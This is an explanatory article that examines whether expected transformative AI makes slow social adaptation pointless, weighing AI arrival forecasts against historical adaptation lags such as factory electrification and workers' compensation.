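# Does the arrival of advanced AI make slow social adaptation unnecessary? The timeline argument and its critics

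## What is the timeline argument?

The timeline argument is that slow social adjustment to technology is not worth pursuing, because transformative AI will arrive before the adjustment is complete. It usually concerns projects that take decades, such as retraining a workforce, reforming a pension system or rebuilding an industry. Proponents expect work on such projects to be wasted, because AI will either finish them first or make them unnecessary. Critics dispute the predicted dates for AI's arrival, the assumed pace of social change, and the idea that what people do before AI arrives will not matter afterwards.

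### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016) set it out there in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a more inclusive term than the existing ones, and he defined it by AI's effects. Many readers underestimated how large a change he meant, so Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On his charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

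A definition based on effects is hard to apply. Karnofsky's examples include AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for such advances to bring about a change on the scale of an industrial revolution. The arrival of such AI is also hard to date. Muehlhauser suggests that by 1810 the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been close to guaranteed, although most of it still lay ahead. "Arrival" can mean when the outcome becomes more or less fixed or when people's lives change, and decades may separate the two.

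*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Authors set different thresholds for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and depth of mental skills of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general and that Hassabis leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. It recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

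The difference between AGI and transformative AI matters for the timeline argument. A laboratory could build a system that passes the well-educated-adult test without immediately changing how hospitals, courts and pension funds operate. Transformative AI, by definition, has changed society, so a forecast of when it will arrive includes an assumption about how quickly people will adopt it. Anyone who takes the date from an AGI forecast and the consequences from the definition of transformative AI leaves out the years of adoption in between.

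In this literature, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. A single year can at best summarize that distribution. Open Philanthropy's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was one point on such a distribution, and someone could accept that figure while thinking 2060 far more likely.

*Social adaptation* means the changes in laws, organisations, skills, habits and norms by which a society learns to live with a technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of measures against the dangers of AI: those that inhibit dangerous uses of a capability that has already spread, those that block or soften the first harm when such a use occurs, and those that limit the damage that follows. The paper applies these categories to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control over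 AI.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology's use through a society, including the changes in organisation that its use requires. Diffusion can happen well before adaptation, so a country may widely use machines that its laws do not yet fit. The *adaptation lag* is the time between a technology becoming available and society adjusting to it.

### Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that the parts of a culture change at different speeds. Machines, buildings and materials tend to change first. The laws, customs and institutions people use to cope with them change later, and until they do, the two fit badly. Ogburn called this *cultural lag* and tried to measure it.

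Ogburn's main case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to show that the employer had been negligent, and nineteenth-century courts let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. These rules did little harm while most people worked on farms or with hand tools, but they served railway and factory workers badly. Ogburn judged that the country needed near-automatic compensation by some point between 1850 and 1870 and got it around 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s also held earlier.

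Ogburn attributed the American states' delay in adopting workers' compensation to legislatures that met every two years, to the fact that one group needed the reform while the whole society had to pass it, and to people's attachment to established ways. The idea was already available, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 did by January 1922. Most of the lag came before the first successful step, and the injuries happened during that time.

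*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked the concept as subjective, although many intellectuals kept using it. In the accident case, for example, the end of the lag is on record, but its beginning depends on Ogburn's judgement of when reform was due, and another observer could move it by twenty years.

Ogburn allowed that a society might work out its adaptation before the material change came, but he thought this would require a very high degree of planning and prediction. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why prediction is so hard, in an argument now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him on this point: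 "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his description of control as "costly and slow" by the time the harms are plain.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep control of technology despite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite the dilemma and few engage with his remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can correct later, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a few very large and specialised ones. People can take all of these steps early, before they know a technology's effects, and none requires a correct forecast.

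The dilemma can support or undermine the timeline argument, depending on how advanced AI affects late correction. If advanced AI makes late correction easy, waiting does little harm and Collingridge's worry loses its force. If it makes late correction harder than it was with any earlier technology, steering is possible only before advanced AI arrives, and the case for early work becomes stronger. This is an empirical question that the date of arrival does not settle.

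### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI will arrive by some date.
2. The adaptation in question would take longer than that.
3. Once transformative AI has arrived, the work done on the adaptation no longer matters.
4. So the adaptation is not worth pursuing now.

Whether premise 2 is true depends heavily on which adaptation is in question. The age structure of a population shifts over generations and nobody can speed it up much, while a rule that makes companies report accidents may take a year. The speeds have to be compared separately for each adaptation, so a person who accepts the argument for one problem doesn't yet have a reason to accept it for another.

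The conclusion in step 4 also depends on an unstated premise, that the adaptation does little or no good until it is complete. But an unfinished adaptation can still help people. The American states that passed compensation laws in 1911 and 1912 helped injured workers at once, years before the rest of the country followed.

A little notation shows how much has to be true together. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives before the work is complete. Let *V* be the value of the finished work if AI has not arrived, *W* the value that survives if it has, and *B* the benefits along the way. The work is then worth

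*B* + (1 − *p*)*V* + *pW*

and people should do it if this exceeds its cost. The timeline argument sets *B* and *W* at or near zero and *p* near one. Even then a remainder is left. With *p* at 90%, the work keeps a tenth of its ordinary value, which is enough to justify it wherever that value is more than ten times the cost.

### Three reasons why the work might stop mattering

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, and people hold it for quite different reasons.

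One claim is that *AI will solve the problem*. On this view, climate change and the decline of manufacturing are hard technical tasks that much more capable AI will do faster and better than people can today. To support this claim for a particular problem, someone has to show that a shortage of knowledge or skill is what holds the solution back, and that people would adopt the solution once AI had found it. Ogburn's accident case shows how slow adoption can be, because the solution existed in Germany for a quarter of a century before any American state had a general law in force. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that builds on Collingridge, lists what a society needs to act on a risk it understands: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. More capable AI would plainly add to technical competence,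 but it is much less clear how it would confer legal authority.

Another reason is that *the problem will disappear*, because AI will have changed the conditions that caused it. If machines do the work, for example, there is no labour shortage to solve. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes a world with AI that can do almost anything people can do, robots that come close to matching people at physical tasks, and large advances in materials and manufacturing. Labour would no longer grow slowly, skills would no longer be expensive to replicate, and change could go faster than people adapt. In one scenario, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build copies of themselves. By 2075 there are ten trillion robots and as many digital minds doing research, with no planning rules or worried employees to slow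 them down.

Supporting premise 3 with a picture like this requires identifying the condition that a given problem depends on and showing that AI would remove it. Saying that everything will be different is not specific enough. The robots on Ceres avoid human institutions by operating where there are none, and it is hard to see how that alone would help an underfunded pension scheme on Earth. Second Thoughts does not draw the timeline argument's conclusion either. The author thinks AI of this kind is likely within 50 years but not imminent, grants that regulation and politics will slow things down for a while, and ends by recommending that people build the institutional capacity to handle change.

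The last reason is that *something else will decide the outcome*. If advanced AI leads to human extinction, the state of the pension system that year will not matter. A milder variant replaces extinction with *lock-in*, a state in which early choices about power, rules or values become very hard to reverse. Supporting this reason requires evidence about how likely such an outcome is and whether adaptation can influence it. Competent regulators, tested emergency plans and laws that assign liability might lower the chance of a catastrophe or change what gets locked in. If they do, the premise fails for that kind of adaptation, even if it holds for pensions.

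A person may hold all three views at once and add up their probabilities. AI may solve the problem, the problem may disappear, or nobody may be left to have it. This form of reasoning is valid, but evidence for one outcome does not support the others. For the argument to work, the total must leave almost no chance that advanced AI arrives and the old problem remains.

### "2100 is not a real year"

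Scott Alexander's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* comes closer than most writing to stating the whole argument. It appeared on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2022, and as a podcast episode on 5 August (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). The essay is about falling birth rates, a slow social change, but its reasoning has the same form as the timeline argument.

For most of the essay, Alexander argues on demographic grounds, without relying on AI, that fears of underpopulation are exaggerated. World population will keep growing for most of the century. Immigration will take the United States from about 330 million people to about 430 million by 2100. Japan will shrink a lot, to 70 million, as will China, to 800 million, but East Asia will still have more people than it did in 1920, when Westerners panicked about its large population. He concedes that ageing will burden the young or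 force later retirement, and that a smaller population may innovate somewhat less.

Near the end he says his real argument is that "2100 is not a real year" and that thinking about it at all is a mistake. He expects a technological singularity before then, meaning a change so profound that it isn't worth speculating about what follows. He thinks AI will probably cause it, and that if AI doesn't, genetic engineering for intelligence will. He puts the chance that neither will at 5–10% and chooses not to think much about that case. Even 2050 has begun to seem unreal to him, though he gives it even odds of happening.

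The 5–10% is his estimate that neither of two technologies will arrive by 2100, so on his view the chance that transformative AI in particular fails to arrive must be at least that high. The estimate assumes that humanity does not die of something else first, and he offers it as an impression, without a derivation. He adds that if the changes fall short of a singularity, they will probably still be large enough that underpopulation is not worth speculating about.

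For premise 3, Alexander draws on all three reasons. Genetic engineering would *solve* the slow decline in average intelligence that some demographers fear. Labour shortages would *disappear*, since he can hardly imagine rich countries still having them in 2100. He also raises the possibility that a cloud of microscopic death robots will have replaced the solar system by 2050, in which case *something else* would have decided the matter. Which one comes true makes little difference to his argument, because in each case there is no need to worry now about population in 2100.

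Underpopulation is also a favourable case for the argument, because the horizon was nearly eighty years away and the projected declines are gradual. Even so, Mary Pat Campbell replied in *Against "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries"* that slow population growth is a problem now for public finance, particularly for pensions and systems like Social Security, which it affects well before 2100. Her objection does not depend on any view about AI, because it concerns the benefits along the way that the argument counts as zero.

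Another point in the essay does not depend on dates. Alexander finds it odd to worry about both a future shortage of workers and a surplus of workers whose jobs have gone to machines. He says one has to choose, and he chooses technological unemployment. This is largely right for a single labour market at a single time, and it identifies a real inconsistency in some lists of fears. It is weaker over a longer period, since a country could run short of nurses in the 2030s and have too many office workers in the 2040s. It also doesn't resolve the pension problem. Where pensions depend on taxes on wages, revenue falls both when there are fewer workers and when machines replace them, so the two fears can concern the same budget shortfall.

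### Which premise the critics attack

Few writers defend the timeline argument in general form, and it usually appears as a remark about one problem. Dan Wang's *2025 letter* reports that people at San Francisco parties told him AI will solve manufacturing or climate change, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has made a similar bet on climate. Such remarks rarely include a date, a probability or a reason for premise 3, so anyone who wants to test them has to supply these. These details matter more when the horizon is shorter. Alexander could be wrong by forty years about AI and still be right about 2100, but the same error would undermine a person's reason for losing interest in the problems of the next decade.

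Doubts about forecasts challenge premise 1. The view that AI will spread slowly casts doubt on premise 2, and also on premise 1 if that premise refers to AI that has actually transformed society. If AI's effects have to wait for new laws, new skills and reorganised firms, then much of the social adaptation has to happen before the transformation can, so the transformation cannot fully outpace it.

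Another challenge to premise 2 is that adaptation doesn't take a fixed amount of time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* expects some adaptation to happen by default, but sufficient adaptation to require deliberate action, foresight and considerable investment. If so, the time required depends partly on how hard people try, and deciding not to try would itself make premise 2 true.

Critics who object that advanced AI will not do the adjusting for us dispute premise 3, specifically the hope that AI will solve the problem. Critics who say that a short timeline makes preparation more urgent may fully accept premise 1, but they also reject premise 3 because they think the laws and institutions in place when advanced AI arrives will affect how its arrival goes. Those who, like Campbell, point to the people harmed in the meantime can accept all three premises and still deny that the conclusion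 follows.

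## How soon might transformative AI arrive?

Most forecasters of advanced AI predict when it will reach a particular capability, such as being able to replace the software engineers at an AI company or do nearly all office work, rather than when it will become transformative. Their central estimates range from 2028 to beyond 2050. Most of these estimates don't include the years that adoption would take, which premise 1 has to include.

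### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Much of the case for early dates rests on measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

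Because the horizon has grown exponentially, a forecaster can turn it into a date. If it doubles every *D* days, the time needed to get from a present horizon *h* to a target *H* is

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A task that takes a person a month, or 160 working hours, is 30 times as long, so reaching it would take 4.9 doublings. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Counting from that release, AI models would reach month-long tasks in July 2028, August 2027 or February 2027, respectively, if those rates continued.

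If the target is a year of work (2,000 hours), the dates run from December 2027 to mid-2030. The choice of target and doubling time matters more than the error in any one measurement. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, but at the middle doubling time that uncertainty shifts the date by only four or five months either way.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. The data were weaker, but time horizons again grew roughly exponentially, though their lengths differed greatly between fields. If the horizon in some field were a hundred times shorter and doubled every 131 days, that field would trail by about two and a half years. Because steady exponential growth closes even large gaps in ability quickly, people who trust the trend expect AI to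 soon do well even at work it now does badly.

METR explains that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The people it times start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, and a professional who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks also have clearer instructions than ordinary work, and a program can score the results. Most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

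The measure is also near its ceiling. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A revision, mostly to the mix of tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's current tasks are too short to show clearly whether growth has slowed.

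### Modelling the automation of AI research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasts when AI will take over AI research, which could set off an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses two milestones. An *Automated Coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because METR's trend had continued at its faster recent pace.

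By August the group was relying less on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In April Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year because a new model impressed him. The group now prefers *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

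The starting value for uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, and starting there brings the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 pushes the date back to spring 2029. Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer using uplift, AI companies' revenue and the time horizon separately, which he counts as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group allows that it may have unknowingly favoured its existing views.

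Since August the group has also assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Regulation or deliberate pauses would make the dates later.

### Asking experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting events. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The experts also differ widely, with about half of the variation in their forecasts coming from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

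In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date for that agreement is 2050. People often quote 2050 without this condition, but the two figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's overall median is later.

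*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews five groups of forecasters. It concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

### Current forecasts

Individual writers have also explained their reasoning in detail. The previous section discussed Scott Alexander's remark that 2100 is not a real year. He gave his own dates in June 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Ege Erdil, of the research organisation Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI would develop much more slowly. Kokotajlo gave another estimate in an August 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

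| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) |
| *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, August 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Median: end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
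| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 30% within 10 years, 50% within about 20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI: AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. A company could do without human programmers long before AI outperformed strong professionals in every office occupation. But definitions cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is, if anything, harder to build than the panel's AGI, yet a reader of the August update noted that Kokotajlo's median for it was less than two and a half years away. He and the panel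 expect different things to happen, and much depends on whether AI will speed up AI research. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his own model.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

If AI systems do AI research, and better software lets the same chips run more of them, each doubling in efficiency doubles the research workforce. If doubling the workforce then more than doubles efficiency again, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates without new chips, but if it yields less than a doubling, progress slows.

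*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the returns to AI software research are generally high enough for AI to accelerate its own development. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper calculates AI's total cognitive labour from computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, and finds that it grows about 25-fold a year, more than 500 times faster. Once AI's contribution rivals that of people, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now.

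Critics object that the comparison counts improvements in AI hardware and software but leaves out improvements in human researchers' tools. The objection is fair, but it changes the conclusion only modestly. Even if better tools doubled human researchers' output every year, AI labour growing 25-fold a year would quickly overtake it.

A more damaging criticism is that the 25-fold rate may not last. Its components depend on one another, since investors would buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then slow down. Moorhouse replies that the computing power used to train models has already grown about a hundred-million-fold since the present type of model appeared. He says someone who knew only that trend should spread their guesses about when it will end across many further tenfold increases.

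The evidence on returns is thin. It comes from four fields of software, all much narrower than AI research. Two of them involve machine learning, and the data cover only ten years for one and four years for the other. Moorhouse answers that narrow fields may run out of good ideas sooner than broad ones, in which case the estimates would be too low for AI research. Even so, he puts the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at only about 40%, and he does not expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive skill by 2030.

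Moorhouse also grants that the slowest steps limit the pace of the whole process. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster and cannot help with the rest, the researcher gets at most 25% more done. Erdil thinks such limits will hold back AI research, because it needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power and data. Many software improvements work only at large scale, where they are expensive to test. He gives about a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He describes his arguments as not very strong, and says that if they fail, such a speed-up is about as likely as not.

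### The case for several decades

Erdil's positive case starts from revenue. He estimates that wages for remote work total about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asks when sales by the chip maker Nvidia would reach that level. If sales kept growing exponentially, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 growth had been closer to linear, with annual revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. He expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent is internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but by his count has at most doubled twice more since 2000, after inflation.

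Erdil reaches a similar date from computing power. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵, which makes the chips equal to four million brains. If computing prices keep falling at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year, the chips in use in 20 years would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Erdil treats this as a reasonable default for when AI's work overtakes that of people, because he expects AI to use at least as much computing power as a brain on the tasks that people do well.

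As one reader pointed out in reply, Nvidia's sales measure what companies put into AI rather than what they get out of it, which weakens the revenue argument. Revenue from customers who pay for AI is a better guide, and it has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years by August 2026, though they expect this growth to slow soon. One company's growth doesn't show that the whole industry can keep doubling for eight years, but it does mean that the slowdown on which multi-decade forecasts depend has not yet happened.

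### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

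Superforecasters have shortened their longer forecasts too. In 2022 they put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. This implies about a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century. In 2026 their median arrival date, again assuming AGI arrives this century, was 2047. The two questions define AGI differently, so only the direction of the change means much.

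Apparent slowdowns have also misled people. In spring 2025, GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and critics of short timelines took this as a sign that progress might be levelling off. Moorhouse agreed that early dates looked less likely than they had six months before. METR's figures for the best models then rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November.

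Events have moved more slowly than the best-known fast forecast predicted. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. They presented it as roughly their single most likely course, though their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. In August 2026, they estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. These last two errors concern how governments and the public respond to AI, and they fit the view that societies react more slowly than laboratories advance, though the sample is very small.

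### From capability to transformation

Alexander dates capability and adoption separately. His *diffusion gap* is the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Adding ten years to his median date of 2034 for the capability gives about 2044, although medians do not add exactly. His most likely scenario is faster, with more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s.

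Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over this distinction. One offered a bet, reasoning that a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 should mean a 25% chance that office employment would collapse by the end of that year. Others replied that what AI can do differs from what it actually does. On Alexander's numbers, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and a gap of under three years is about 6%, if the two are independent.

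Forecasters also disagree on the order of events. Alexander's median forecast puts AI that surpasses the greatest human experts only four years after AGI, so he expects such AI to exist while offices are still adopting its predecessors. Kokotajlo also expects AI companies to automate their own research first, but he thinks society will change much more slowly than AI's speed of thought would suggest, because people will still think at their usual pace. Erdil expects the reverse order, because he thinks AI must spread through much of the economy before its progress can accelerate.

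The relevant date depends on why someone thinks present work will stop mattering. For those who fear that AI will escape human control, the capability date may be enough, because a catastrophe could begin in a laboratory. The later date applies to the hope that AI will repair a pension system or remove the need for one, because people must first put the AI to use.

The timeline argument requires near-certainty for work that takes ten years, and neither date provides it. An adaptation begun now would finish in 2036. Halstead's 80% by 2035 is among the highest forecasts, but it covers only programming and assumes that nothing slows development. Alexander gives 75% for the broader capability only by 2045. His figures imply that AI will probably not be doing half of knowledge work by 2036, so a ten-year project would keep more than half the value it would otherwise have, even if AI's arrival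 made the finished work worthless.

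## How long did societies take to adapt to earlier technologies?

According to Premise 2 of the timeline argument, social adaptation takes longer than the wait for transformative AI. Past technologies give some idea of how long adaptation takes. Businesses usually needed decades to make good use of a major invention, and governments often took longer to control its harms. The durations vary widely and depend on which events a historian treats as the start and end.

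### Electricity in American factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. In 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison began selling electricity, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The factory share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David suggests that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos in wide use but found no sign of their effect in the productivity statistics.

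Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explained the delay using accounts from engineers and factory owners of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts linked the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in an entire room.

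At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. The switch gained little, because large steam engines were already fairly efficient and fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs. Even the next system, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft, typically cut coal use by only 20–25%, which lowered total costs by less than 1%.

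The larger gains came from putting a motor on each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the others, and run cranes through the space that the shafts had occupied. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter. Manufacturers who had switched to electric driving often reported 20–30% more output with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, according to a 1901 summary by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University.

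Engineers therefore knew of the main benefit about twenty years before most of industry obtained it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also had to become cheaper. Its price fell substantially after 1914–1917, partly because political changes freed power companies from most town regulation, which let them build regional networks. In the 1920s, firms had good reasons to invest, and many built single-storey factories designed for electric power. By 1929, motors supplied nearly 80% of factory power.

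Productivity rose late and then quickly. Manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used to produce it for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of industries. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers for longer, which also raised output.

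The first electric motor in a factory probably dates from 1883, and the productivity surge came about forty years later. The last factories took much longer to change. A shoe factory in Maine still ran its machines from a motor-driven line shaft in 1962.

### Why the benefits show up late

Reorganising a factory takes work that official statistics mostly do not count as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this distorts productivity figures for any technology that many industries can use. Firms have to develop new processes, products and skills before they benefit from the technology. The statistics understate productivity growth while firms do this work and overstate it once the work pays off.

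Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm buys new machines, and for two years ten of the employees redesign the work and train the others. Sales fall to $9 million a year. Statisticians count the same number of employees and 10% less output, so they record a fall in productivity. But the firm also produced about $1 million worth of new methods each year, which will be useful for years, so its true output is still $10 million a year.

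In the third year everyone returns to ordinary production, and the new methods raise sales to $10.4 million. Measured output per employee rises by nearly 16%, but true output rises by only 4%. That entire increase is a 20% return on the $2 million the firm spent on redesign. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

The effect can be large and last a long time. Counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. In a 2018 draft, they put the difference at 11.3% for the end of 2004, so the gap was still growing decades after offices began buying computers.

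A J-curve is hard to identify while it is happening, because productivity can be flat both when firms are still learning to use a technology and when the technology will never be worth much. It can be hard to identify afterwards too. Devine's figures show that output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by 30% between 1899 and 1919 and then rose by about half in ten years. This looks like a J-curve for electricity, but the ratio had also fallen by 30% between 1879 and 1899, when factories had hardly any electric motors.

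### Measuring the lag across countries

A single case might be unusual, so economists have also estimated delays for many technologies at once. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the arrival date from how the technology's use later grew.

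In simplified form, the method fits a curve to each country's use of a technology:

log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so the bend in the curve indicates how long the technology has been there. A later arrival moves the curve to the right, and lighter use moves it down. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends the method to measure the downward shift as well.

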